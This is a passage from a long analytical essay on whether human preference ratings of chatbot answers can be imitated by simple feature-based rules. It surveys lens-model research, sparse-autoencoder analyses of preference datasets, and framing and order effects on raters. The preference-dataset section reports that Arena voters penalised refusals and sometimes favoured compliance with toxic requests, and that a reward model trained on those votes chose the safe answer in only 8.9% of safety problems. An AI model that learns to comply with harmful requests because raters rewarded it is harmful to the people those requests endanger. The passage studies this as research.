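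Different weights work almost equally well because weighted sums of the same cues tend to be correlated. Dawes gives the example of x + 2y and 2x + y, which have a correlation of 0.80 when x and y are uncorrelated. If x and y have a correlation of 0.5, the figure rises to 0.93, and if they have a correlation of −0.5, it falls to 0.50. Two imitators using these rules would agree closely on the answers of a chatbot that usually gives quantities when it names a substance, but much less on the answers of a new chatbot that tends to do only one or the other.

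Results also depend on the scale of the cues, because linearity, like smoothness, depends on how we represent the input. Robert Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to judge which 30 of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers got 74% right, linear models of their judgments got 72%, and 77% of the officers did better than their own models. Dawes treats this as the one published exception to the success of bootstrapping. But Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions, with a few extreme values. When he rescaled the ratios and refitted the models to the same judgments of the same firms, 72% of the models did better than the officers they modeled.

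### Where the cues come from

In most of these studies, the researcher had turned each case into a few numbers. Meehl's clinicians saw 11 scores, whereas a clinician who meets a patient has to decide what to notice. The lens model assumes that this step has been done, although it may require most of the expertise. Dawes describes a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, coded what they saw and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings barely correlated with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the coded features did predict survival. Dawes concludes that people are much better at selecting and coding information than at combining it.

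Karelaia and Hogarth's data suggest that judges look simpler when the researcher supplies the cue values. In environments with more than three cues, Rs averaged 0.83 when the values were supplied and 0.75 when judges had to infer them. Across all environments, C was 0.03 with supplied cues and 0.13 with inferred ones, perhaps because judges who inferred the cues were using information that the researcher had not recorded.

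A rater who reads a chatbot's answer has to work out every cue, for example by recognising a dangerous substance from a trade name, slang term or misspelling. The lens model studies therefore support only the conditional form of step 1, that the verdict is fairly simple given the right features. They cannot show whether a pretrained network has those features.

### Judgments that depend on patterns

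Some judges do more than add up cues, even when the cues are ready-made. In *Three Models of Clinical Judgment* (1968), Nancy Wiggins and Paul Hoffman used the 29 clinicians in Meehl's data to compare linear rules with patterned ones, in which the meaning of one score can depend on the others. Patterned rules better described 16 of the 29 clinicians. This is compatible with Goldberg's results, because a clinician can respond consistently to patterns that do little to improve the diagnosis. Goldberg scored models on how well they predicted the diagnosis, whereas a model meant to imitate a clinician has to predict that clinician's judgments.

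A company that trained one linear imitator for all 29 clinicians would miss this difference between them. It would also miss the difference if it only checked whether the imitator was more accurate than the clinicians, since linear models usually are. A better check is to fit a linear rule and a patterned rule to part of each clinician's ratings and compare how well they predict the rest. If the patterned rule predicts better, the clinician's verdict function contains stable interactions that the linear imitator lacks.

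The value of one option can also depend on the other options. In a 2021 paper in *Science*, Joshua Peterson and co-authors trained neural networks to predict people's choices between two gambles in thousands of problems. Some networks computed the value of each gamble separately and then compared the two values, as classical theories of choice assume. In the most accurate network, the value of one gamble could depend on the other.

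AI developers often give raters the same kind of task, asking them to choose the better of two answers. If a rater values each answer separately, 100 scores are enough to predict the choice in all 4,950 pairs of 100 answers. If an answer's value changes with its rival, there may be no set of 100 scores that reproduces the choices, and a model of the rater has to evaluate both answers together. Peterson's result may not carry over to long texts, because gambles consist of a few stated amounts and probabilities. But it shows that the value people give an option can depend on the alternative even when all the cues are explicit, and that a network with enough data and a suitable form can learn to predict such choices.

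## Which features predict human preferences between AI answers

To make a preference dataset, researchers collect prompts, have language models write two or more answers to each, and ask people which answer is better. AI developers then train reward models on these choices. In the lens model studies, a researcher had already turned each case into a few numbers, but chatbot answers are free text. Researchers can guess which features matter, such as length or politeness, and test those. They can also have a program search the answers for features, which may find some that nobody thought to test.

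A dataset can show a preference for a feature only if the answers differ on it. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the choices can't show whether raters value politeness. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) therefore look first for features that vary within pairs, then for those that predict which answer raters choose.

### From two answers to 32 features

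An embedding is a list of numbers that a pretrained network computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The embeddings in this study have 1,536 numbers. Subtracting answer B's embedding from answer A's gives a list of the same length that captures how the two answers differ, though the individual numbers are hard to interpret.

A sparse autoencoder turns this difference into readable features. It is a small network that learns to rebuild its input from a limited set of features, most of which must be zero for any input. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset, without using the raters' choices. They used 32 features, about four of which are active for a typical pair. A positive value means that answer A shows more of the feature, and a negative value means that answer B does.

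To name a feature, a language model reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description, such as "uses emojis". A second language model, given only the description, decides which answer in each of 300 other pairs shows more of the feature. These decisions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the features' actual values, and about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed a significance test, so the names are only rough guides to what the features measure.

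The last step is logistic regression, which predicts the choice from a weighted sum:

P(A chosen) = σ(α + β₁z₁ + … + β₃₂z₃₂)

The z's are the feature values for the pair, the β's are weights fitted to the raters' choices, α is a constant, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose answer A uses more lists than answer B (z = 1.5, β = 0.4) and hedges more (z = 1, β = −0.3), and α and the other z's are zero. The sum is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, which gives A a 57% chance of being chosen.

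In one dataset, some raters also explained their choices in writing. A language model compared 5,000 of these explanations with the features. It classified 60% as mentioning at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

### How well the features predict choices

Movva and colleagues measure how well a model predicts raters' choices by the AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model gives answer A a higher chance of being chosen in a random comparison where the rater chose A than in a random comparison where the rater chose B. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

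They compared the 32 features with two stronger predictors. One is a linear rule that uses all 1,536 numbers in the embedding difference. The other is a reward model they fine-tuned from Llama-3.2-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. They studied seven datasets, but the published averages match the averages of the five in this table.

| Dataset | 32 features | Full embedding | Reward model | Features' share of the reward model's gain over chance |
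|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | 0.700 | 0.712 | 0.716 | 93% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.711 | 0.769 | 70% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.647 | 0.789 | 30% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.770 | 0.833 | 65% |
| Average | 0.672 | 0.703 | 0.766 | 67% |

The 67% is the average of the five shares. Dividing the features' average gain (0.172) by the reward model's (0.266) instead gives 65%. A weighted sum of 32 features therefore achieves about two thirds of the reward model's gain. The reward model's score is not a noise ceiling, so the features' share of everything predictable could be smaller.

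The AUC also makes the features look closer to the reward model than a measure of information does. If each predictor's scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for each choice, then the features' AUC of 0.672 corresponds to about 0.07 bits of information about each choice, and the reward model's AUC of 0.766 to about 0.17 bits. Goldblum and colleagues tested for structure by measuring how far a predictor can compress the labels. By that measure, the features would capture only about 40% of what the reward model captures.

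Reducing the embedding's 1,536 numbers to 32 features lowers the average AUC by 0.031, only a third of the gap between the 32 features and the reward model. The reward model beats even the full embedding by 0.063. Raising the number of features to 128 did not improve prediction. The reward model has other advantages. It reads the prompt as well as the answers, can combine features in non-linear ways, and adjusts its internal features during training.

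These advantages matter most in HH-RLHF, which the AI company Anthropic built from conversations that include both ordinary and harmful requests. Raters plausibly want a refusal when the request is dangerous and help when it is harmless. This preference has the same form as the Type II rule from the category-learning experiments ("one or the other but not both"), which no weighted sum of the two features can express. When Movva and colleagues added terms that combine the prompt with the answers, the linear rule's AUC on HH-RLHF rose from 0.647 to 0.674, closing about a fifth of the gap to the reward model. The average improvement across datasets was less than 0.01, so simple combinations of prompt and answer explain only part of the gap.

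### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues estimated each feature's effect with a regression that included only that feature and the difference in length between the two answers. They report how much an answer's win rate (the chance that the rater chooses it) changes when it shows more of the feature than the other answer, with length held constant.

The datasets come from different settings. Arena is a public website where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous chatbots. The PRISM and Community Alignment projects asked participants to start conversations about values. PKU-SafeRLHF focuses on safety. The Reddit data consist of human-written comments, with upvotes as the labels.

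| Feature of the answer | Dataset | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses headings, lists and bold text | Arena | +19 |
| Uses prose instead of lists | Community Alignment | −48 |
| Refuses the user's request | Arena | −31 |
| Complies with a violent or illegal request | HH-RLHF | −14 |
| Complies with a harmful request | PKU-SafeRLHF | −34 |
| Uses informal language or slang | Reddit | +7 |
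| Keeps a neutral, formal tone | PRISM | +9 |
| Gives a definitive answer | Reddit | +8 |
| Asserts definitive opinions | PRISM | −8 |

Markdown, the markup that produces headings and bold text, has a large effect for something that does not change an answer's content. Some of this effect may come from other features that tend to accompany formatting, since each regression controls only for length. For the same reason, we cannot add the estimated effects together.

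Arena voters penalised refusals, and in the clearest cases they chose an answer that complied with a toxic request over one that rightly refused it. Raters in HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF favoured refusals. Because the feature descriptions differ slightly between datasets, Movva and colleagues also had a language model check for the same twelve features in 10,000 pairs of answers from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena voters strongly favoured an informal tone, while PRISM raters penalised it more than any other tested feature.

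A short rule can therefore fit one dataset and fail on the next. If a developer mixes Arena with HH-RLHF without marking the source of each pair, a single weight for refusals must compromise between Arena voters who dislike them and HH-RLHF raters who often want them. A second set of weights and a source label would cover both groups, and may add little description length. But the imitator needs a signal of which setting it is in, and even within one dataset the weights average over raters who disagree.

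Some differences between PRISM and Community Alignment come from the answers rather than the raters, so raters with identical tastes would still have produced different weights in the two projects. Both gave participants the same instruction, but the autoencoders found different features in each. PRISM drew its answers from 21 language models, and these answers differed mostly in style, tone and willingness to engage with a topic. Community Alignment asked one model for four answers with diverse values, and these differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options.

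Which features predict preferences also depends on the prompts. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although 75% of the raters described their politics as centre or left. Judging by the examples, the raters probably disliked the irrelevance. In one, a user asks what to wear to a formal event, and an answer urges them to rent or buy second-hand. A rule that penalises any mention of sustainability predicts the raters' choices well as long as the topic is irrelevant to the prompt, but it would become less accurate if users asked about sustainable clothing.

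Regression shows only that a feature correlates with voters' choices. Movva and colleagues also tested what a reward model learns from those choices. They trained one on Arena and found that it picked the safe answer in only 8.9% of a benchmark's safety problems, compared with 25% for guessing. They then reversed the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, with no clear loss on the rest of the benchmark. The first reward model had evidently learned the voters' dislike of refusals and applied it to new cases.

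### Linear models with other features

In 2024, Dongyoung Go and co-authors proposed an earlier version of this approach, called compositional preference models. A language model scores each answer on features that experts have chosen, and a logistic regression combines the scores. In *Dataset Featurization* (2025), Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues replace the experts with a search. One language model compares texts and proposes yes/no features, and the program keeps those that most help another language model predict the texts. They report that preference models built on these features match or exceed those built on the experts' features. As with the autoencoder, the search does not use the raters' choices, which are needed only to fit the weights.

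*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that is also a weighted sum of features, but a large one. It passes the activations from halfway through a language model into a sparse autoencoder and adds up the active features with learned weights. The autoencoder has 16 times as many features as the layer has units. For a model with eight billion parameters, that means 65,536 features, of which 192 can be active at once. Training on 80,000 preference pairs adjusts both the weights and the layers below the autoencoder. Zhang and colleagues report better results than ordinary reward models. This suggests that the step from features to score can be linear without much loss, though that doesn't make the whole rule short.

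Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, find features by asking a language model to compare two items at a time. The model names the features on which the items differ and the item that is stronger on each, and a second call merges similar names. A statistical model then estimates every item's score on every feature from two probabilities:

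P(feature mentioned) = σ(f(Δ) + γ)

P(first item stronger, if mentioned) = σ(Δ + β)

Δ is the difference between the two items' scores on the feature, and f(Δ) grows with the size of that difference. The constants γ and β account for the language model's tendency to mention the feature and its bias towards the item it reads first. The language model is more likely to mention the feature when the difference is large, so the lack of a mention is also evidence that the two items are similar on that feature.

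They applied this to arguments between people rather than to AI answers. On the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, users post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. The task was to predict which of two replies had changed the poster's mind, and the table shows accuracy on 800 new pairs.

| Predictor | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Features that researchers designed by hand | 3,205 | 63.75% |
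| Reliable features found by comparison | 16 | 62.13% |
| Embedding | 3,072 | 61.63% |
| Features a language model proposed without seeing the debates | 16 | 61.25% |
| Length of the reply | 1 | 59.25% |
| A language model's direct guess | none | 56.94% |

Each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the first four methods are indistinguishable. Sixteen readable features did about as well as thousands of opaque ones, but length alone gave three quarters of their gain over guessing. The features that the language model proposed without seeing the debates are more informative. The model had apparently learned in pretraining what tends to persuade people, but a logistic regression fitted to past outcomes used such features better than a language model that predicted the winner directly.

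In a second application, Arnaudo and colleagues had four language models judge 2,000 pairs drawn from 100 student essays, and repeated this with another 100 essays. They modelled each verdict using the sum of the two essays' differences on 6 to 16 named features. On comparisons left out of the fit, the predicted probabilities had 72% to 85% less squared error than a constant prediction of one half. But the model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two essays' totals across features, so the good fit shows that one score per essay is nearly enough to predict a judge's choices, not that the named features determine that score. The method also fits the scores of these particular essays, each of which appeared in 40 comparisons, so the result applies to new pairings of essays already used in the fit.

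These language models therefore behaved more like a rater who values each answer separately than like the people in Peterson's gambling study, who could value one option differently depending on the other. The study of preference datasets cannot show whether human raters value each answer separately. Its linear rules depend on the difference between two answers, and a standard reward model scores each answer by itself, so neither is designed to detect whether an answer's value changes with the answer it is compared to.

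### How much of the rule comes from pretraining

The rule that Movva and colleagues fitted to each dataset has 32 weights and a constant. At eight bits each, they take up 264 bits, about as much as 33 characters of plain text. With the error rates used earlier, the Occam bound for noisy labels requires about 38,000 comparisons to guarantee that such a rule will generalize to new ones. Far fewer may be enough in practice. Dawes's rule of thumb is at most 20 examples per cue, which comes to at most 640 for 32 cues.

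The encoder that produces the 32 features has 32 × 1,536 = 49,152 weights, or about 390,000 bits at the same precision, and it takes its input from a much larger embedding network. The rule is therefore short only if both networks are taken as given. They learned from text without seeing the raters' choices. On HH-RLHF, the team found much the same features with a different embedding network and with different random starting values, so the short rule does not seem to depend on one lucky set of features.

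These findings support a limited version of step 1 of the four-step argument. For open-ended questions, much of what a reward model can predict about people's choices is close to a weighted sum of a few dozen features that a pretrained network supplies. The studies don't show whether the remaining third is also simple.

Some of it could depend on features that the autoencoder missed. The autoencoder keeps the features that best reconstruct the embedding differences, so it can miss a rare or subtle one that matters a lot to raters. Another method, Inverse Constitutional AI, has a language model propose principles that explain the choices. Movva and colleagues took the top ten features from each method in five datasets and put them into the same regressions. Of the 50 features from each method, 34 from the autoencoder and 21 from Inverse Constitutional AI still helped to predict choices, so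 each method's top ten lacked something that the other's had. Searches can also miss features that are known to be present. When Arnaudo and colleagues planted 16 features in artificial cover letters, their own method recovered all of them, but a strong language model that read all 200 letters at once recovered only 13.

The rest could be judgment that no short list of features captures, and the choice of data makes such judgment hard to detect. Movva and colleagues removed prompts with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding questions, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode whether an answer is correct. From Reddit they kept only pairs in which one comment had at least twice as many upvotes as the other, and from PRISM only each conversation's best-ranked and worst-ranked answers. These filters leave mostly clear preferences about taste and exclude much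 of the checking that a safety rater has to do. Two answers that recommend 50 and 500 milligrams of the same medicine probably have very similar embeddings, so a weighted sum of features drawn from those embeddings would give them nearly the same score.

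## Experiments on context, order and framing in human ratings

The predictors in the preference studies received only the prompt and the answers. A rater also reads instructions, uses a form with its own wording, and has usually just rated something else. A context effect occurs when one of these circumstances changes the verdict on the same item. If an answer gets "harmful" on one form and "acceptable" on another, the verdict isn't a function of the answer alone, because a function gives one output for each input. It may still be a simple function of the answer and the form together, but that helps an imitator only if the company recorded which form the rater used.

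### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of this group, 72% chose the first programme, the sure option. Another group of 155 read the same outcomes described as deaths, so that 400 people would die under the first programme, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

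Each student saw only one version, so we can't tell which students would have switched. But the share fell by 50 percentage points, so if the two groups were alike, at least half of the students would have answered differently under the other wording.

Suppose an imitator has to predict a student's choice when the two versions are equally common. Students choose the sure option 47% of the time overall, so if the version isn't recorded, the best strategy is always to predict the gamble, which is right 53% of the time. If the version is recorded, the imitator can predict the sure option for the "saved" version and the gamble for the "die" version, which is right 72% and 78% of the time, or 75% on average. Recording the version adds one bit of input per choice and supplies about 0.19 bits of information about that choice. Over ten thousand choices, this would save roughly 1,900 bits, far more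 than it takes to write down the correction.

The rule behind the choices may also be short. Tversky and Kahneman explained them by prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and each additional unit matters less than the one before. As a rough illustration, suppose saving x people has value √x, losing x people has value −√x, and each outcome is weighted by its probability. When the options are described in lives saved, the sure option is worth √200, or 14.1, and the gamble is worth a third of √600, or 8.2. When they are described in deaths, the sure option is worth −20 and the gamble −16.3. The same formula gives both majority choices, and the wording affects them only by setting the reference point.

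Descriptions also change choices about real money. In another experiment, where one participant in ten actually played for the prize, 42% of 81 people preferred a 25% chance of $30 to a 20% chance of $45. Another 85 people faced the same overall chances in two stages. They had a 25% chance of reaching the second stage, where they could take $30 for certain or an 80% chance of $45, and they had to choose before the game began. Of these, 74% chose the $30. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people judge the second stage as if they had already reached it. An imitator could distinguish the two versions from the full text, but not from the overall probabilities and prizes alone.

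Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating variation in replicability*, repeated the disease problem with 6,271 people in 36 samples from several countries. The effect, measured by Cohen's d (the difference between two groups divided by the spread within them), was 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. If people split about evenly overall, the gap between the two wordings would be 29 percentage points instead of 50, and an imitator that knew which wording each person saw would predict their choice correctly about 64% of the time instead of 75%. The effect varied between samples no more than expected by chance. It was much the same in the United States and elsewhere, and in laboratories and online, so one correction for the wording would work for all these groups.

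### Question wording, question order and answer scales

The same project repeated other classic experiments on context, and some of the circumstances it varied have close counterparts in a rating task.

| What differed between the groups | Original effect (d) | Replication (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes as lives saved or as deaths | 1.13 | 0.60 |
| "Allow" or "forbid" in the question | 0.65 | 1.96 |
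| Which of two related questions came first | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Range of the answer options | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Who the quoted speaker was | not available | 0.32 |
| Whether earlier photographs showed an American flag | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| Whether the page had faint banknotes behind it | 0.80 | −0.02 |

The "allow" and "forbid" questions go back to a 1941 American survey, in which 62% of respondents said the country should not allow speeches against democracy, but only 46% said it should forbid them. A company could have the same problem if one form asks whether to allow a chatbot to give an answer and another asks whether to forbid it.

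In a 1950 experiment on question order, Americans were more willing to admit communist reporters to the United States if they had first answered a question about American reporters in communist countries, perhaps because they felt obliged to treat both sides alike. Raters may similarly want to be consistent with a mark they have just given. If so, that mark is one of the inputs to their verdict function.

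Answer scales affect people's answers because people use them to judge what is normal. When the options for daily television viewing ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", fewer people reported watching more than two and a half hours than when the options started at two and a half hours. A severity score of 7 may therefore mean different things on two forms with different examples beside the numbers.

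The experiments in the last two rows tested whether a flag in an earlier photograph or a faint pattern behind the page could change people's opinions. If so, almost any detail of a rater's surroundings might matter, and nobody could record them all. Neither effect replicated. Two failed replications cannot show that raters ignore their surroundings, but in this project changes to the question itself had clear effects, while the flag and the pattern had none. The project also presented nearly all its experiments in random order, and none of the effects depended on when in the session people did the experiment.

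### The other options and the way of asking

In 1971, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described preference reversals, in which people choose one gamble over another but then put a higher price on the one they rejected. This typically happens when one gamble offers a good chance of a modest prize and the other a small chance of a large prize, for example a 90% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90. The usual explanation is that people attend more to the size of the prize when they name a price in dollars.

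Companies also collect judgments in more than one way. A rater might choose a short, safe answer over a detailed one but give the detailed one a higher score when rating each separately. A model that assigns every answer a single value could not reproduce both judgments. A model could reproduce both if its input also included whether the rater was choosing or scoring, and it weighted the features differently for each task. This would at most double the number of weights.

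In the decoy effect, which Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto reported in 1982, adding an inferior option changes how people choose between the existing ones. If one chatbot answer is more accurate and another is friendlier, a third might be as unfriendly as the accurate one and slightly less accurate. Hardly anyone will choose the third answer, but adding it may increase the share of people who choose the accurate one, which is clearly better than the third. That increase would contradict any model in which each answer has a value that doesn't depend on the other options, with or without random variation, and the rater chooses the answer with the highest value. In such models, adding an option can reduce the share of people who choose an existing one but never increase it.

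A decoy effect requires a third option, so it can't occur when participants see only two answers. In some preference datasets, such as PRISM, participants could see several answers to the same prompt. Movva and colleagues kept only the best-ranked and worst-ranked answers from PRISM. The answers they dropped may have affected how participants ranked the two that remained.

Position can affect choices even between identical items. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Wu also cites research in which simple changes to the wording or display of an annotation task shifted raters' preferences.

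A consistent preference for one side of the screen adds very little to a verdict function. In the logistic regression that Movva and colleagues used, the constant α can account for a preference for answer A that doesn't depend on what the answers contain. If the company shows the two answers in random order and doesn't record the order, the preference becomes noise. But if raters prefer the right side and the company always shows the new chatbot's answer there, the imitator will overrate the new chatbot.

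### Harm ratings of reworded prompts

The classic experiments mostly used short questions about gambles, policies and products. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for similar effects in ratings collected for AI training and evaluation. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training a chatbot against a reward model. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that we should check whether raters' responses express preferences at all before we combine them. They draw on the theory of constructed preferences, which says that people often build a preference when asked for it, from whatever considerations come to mind, instead of retrieving one they already hold.

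They apply this to ambiguous or value-laden questions, such as whether an answer is harmful, politically neutral or emotionally supportive. They accept that many judgments, particularly those between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer, probably rest on stable preferences.

One of their two datasets comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026). A hundred people rated the same 150 prompts from 0 (as harmless as asking about the weather) to 100 (as harmful as asking how to traffic children). To find prompts with similar meanings, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the prompts' embeddings and kept the seven pairs whose similarity was at least 0.70. One researcher then judged that three pairs made the same request in different words and that the prompts within each of the other four pairs differed in how harmful they were. The table shows the three "equivalent" pairs.

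| Subject of both prompts | Ratings compared | Mean rating, first wording | Mean rating, second wording | More than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 100 | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Reverse-engineering an app to find its weaknesses | 90 | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 91 | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24.2% |

The ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of the 281 comparisons (16.7%). One person gave the first reactor prompt 100 and the second 0. In most comparisons (70.8%), the ratings differed by no more than 15 points.

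The result depends on whether the prompts were equivalent, which is doubtful for at least two pairs. Only one of the app prompts includes a request for detailed steps. The first reactor prompt is about increasing reactivity rapidly while ignoring alarms, whereas the second is about maximising power output, which sounds a little more like an engineering goal. To build the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each seed prompt, graded from benign to clearly harmful, and kept at most two per seed. Prompts close enough to pass the similarity test may well be two versions of one seed, in which case the model wrote them to differ in harm.

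Nobody in this dataset rated the same prompt twice, so we also don't know how often ratings would have differed by more than 30 points with no change of wording. The reactor prompts differed by 14.9 points on average, which suggests that many raters responded to the wording in the same way. The app prompts differed by only 1.1 points on average, so the large individual differences must have gone in both directions and nearly cancelled out. Those differences could have come from inattention, or from raters interpreting the two prompts in different ways.

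The two patterns affect an imitator differently. In the disease problem, the wording was a separate circumstance only because we described the item as a choice between outcomes. Here the item is the prompt, and the imitator reads it word for word. If raters consistently find "ignoring alarms" more worrying than "suppressing automatic shutdown", the imitator can learn this from the text with no extra record. The verdict then varies less smoothly with what the prompt requests, but it may vary quite smoothly with the wording. Differences that cancel out are harder to predict from any text.

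Ghafouri and colleagues also give a higher figure, with ratings differing by at least 15 points in 35.7% of all 673 comparisons. But roughly two thirds of these large differences come from the four pairs that they expected to get different ratings. It is more telling that in 7.9% of comparisons within those four pairs, raters scored the supposedly milder prompt more than 15 points higher. Their follow-up survey on wording had only 15 participants, too few to settle much.

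### Different ratings of the same answer

In PRISM, the other dataset, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of closely similar items rated by the same person. In 136 of these pairs, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had identical prompts and answers, and in 44 of the 65 the answers also came from the same language model. Because the items in these 44 pairs were the same, only the occasion, the surrounding conversation or the rater's attention can account for the differences in rating.

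The researchers sorted the 44 cases by hand. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning answers from people who have no real opinion but respond because someone asked. In one, a person rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences. In one of these, a chatbot declined to say whether Kanye West was a good role model, and a person rated the answer 87 and later 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like inattention, such as a score of 47 for an answer that only repeated the question, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

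These labels are interpretations. The researchers used the type of content to help decide whether a stable preference was plausible, so, unsurprisingly, they labeled all the greetings and none of the political questions as non-attitudes. The sample also contains only cases in which the ratings differed, so it can't be used to estimate how many ratings in general are non-attitudes.

The distinction still matters for the argument about simplicity. If a rating of a greeting is arbitrary, there is no rule to imitate, and the best prediction is the rater's average. The Kanye West ratings might instead follow two short rules, one rewarding balance and one penalising evasion, with the occasion determining which applies. An imitator could learn both rules from enough examples and still be unable to predict which one the rater will use next.

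Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent raters from PluriHarms changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Their simulation drew five raters at a time and called a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. In their detailed results, however, using only the more consistent half of the raters changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%), and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. The 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, since 28 prompts would be 18.7%.

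This calculation also defines "inconsistent" differently. For each rater and each theme, such as privacy or self-harm, it divides the variance of the person's ratings within that theme by the variance expected for a random selection of that person's ratings. It does not measure whether raters change their minds when prompts are reworded. Someone who gives 10 to a question about how banks detect fraud and 90 to a request for help committing it will tend to seem less consistent than someone who gives both 90. This may partly explain why the "consistent" raters gave ratings 13 points higher on average. The simulation shows that the choice of raters affects the majority verdict, but not that the excluded raters had no real preferences.

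Ghafouri and colleagues discuss the objection that richer statistical models could account for these inconsistencies, for example by giving each rater and each item its own parameters. They agree that such models exist, but reply that the models would not distinguish a response with no preference behind it from one that is informative for a given wording. That distinction matters to a company that wants to know what people value. The richer models may be enough for predicting marks, provided that their inputs include the circumstances that change the marks.

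### Reasons given after a choice

A company could try to recover the missing circumstances by asking raters to explain their verdicts. Wu tested how well people's explanations match their choices. Fifty participants compared pairs of AI answers and then justified each choice. In four of each participant's trials, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants detected 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 detected none.

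Some participants defended the swapped answer. One had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the replacement as specific and accurate despite its obvious errors. Other justifications still described the original answer. Nine participants who reported no swaps at the time later described them in a questionnaire, so some people noticed more than they first reported.

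Wu concludes that the way we ask for preferences shapes them. The experiment gives only limited support for this, because participants made their choices before the swap. Those choices could have been entirely stable functions of the answers, even if participants forgot them a moment later. The result is stronger evidence about explanations, because it suggests that a reason written after the choice may describe whatever is on the screen, unlike intermediate judgments recorded along the way.

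### How context affects the length of the rule

The company's computers can record many of the circumstances in these experiments, including the wording of the form, the order of the answers, the previous item and whether the rater was choosing or scoring. With a 5% margin, the Occam bound for noisy marks requires about 139 more marks for every bit added to the rule, so a correction for one circumstance that takes eight bits to write down would require about 1,100 more marks. The company can collect that many, so a context effect of this kind is compatible with a short verdict function. The function takes the circumstance as another input, which the company also has to supply when it uses the imitator.

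Other circumstances may have regular effects on ratings that nobody records. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that prolonged stress or distress may shift raters' preferences, so that their choices partly reflect their own condition. They propose a way to audit data for such shifts but do not claim to have measured one. If distress is unrelated to which answers a rater sees, an imitator without a record of it will learn an average of the calm and distressed verdicts. That average may be simple, but as in the unrecorded version of the disease problem, predictions will be less accurate than they could be with the record.

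An unrecorded circumstance does more damage when it is related to the items. For example, the company might present every medical case in terms of lives saved and every industrial accident in terms of deaths. If people choose as they did in the 1981 study, an imitator that sees only the topic will learn to predict the sure option for medicine and the gamble for accidents, and it will be right 75% of the time. If the company then swaps the two wordings, the imitator's accuracy will fall to 25%. It has learned a short rule that fits all its data, but the rule is based on the topic, when the wording caused the difference in choices.

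Step 1 of the four-step argument is seriously weakened only if verdicts depend on many circumstances in combination. If twenty yes/no circumstances each push the verdict one way or the other, twenty weights of eight bits each are enough to describe their effects, and the bound requires about 22,000 additional marks. If each of the roughly one million combinations of those circumstances can have its own effect, even one bit per combination, to record whether it reverses the verdict, would raise the requirement by about 145 million marks. Recording all the circumstances would not help much, because the company would hardly ever see the same combination twice.

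The replications by Klein and colleagues give some reason to doubt that people's judgments follow a separate rule for every combination of influences. The effect of wording in the disease problem was stable across countries, settings and positions in the session, which is what we would expect if it adds to other influences. The "allow" and "forbid" effect varied in size between samples, although it was significant in the expected direction in 97% of them. The replication also credited a quotation to either George Washington or Osama bin Laden, and the effect of the source was stronger in the United States. These variations look like a few interactions with obvious causes.

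However, these experiments changed one circumstance at a time and used short questions. A company could test its own raters more directly by varying the wording, order, scale and previous item independently and at random, and by repeating some combinations. If their effects combine simply, a model that adds them up should predict new marks about as well as a rater's repeated marks agree with each other.

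## Disagreement between judges and within one judge

A rater who marks the same answer twice under the same conditions may still give two different marks. A model that imitates the rater but sees only the answer can't predict both, so we need to know how often raters contradict themselves before we can say whether 80% accuracy is good. Most companies also employ many raters, and the differences between them may or may not be simple.

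### Level, pattern and occasion noise

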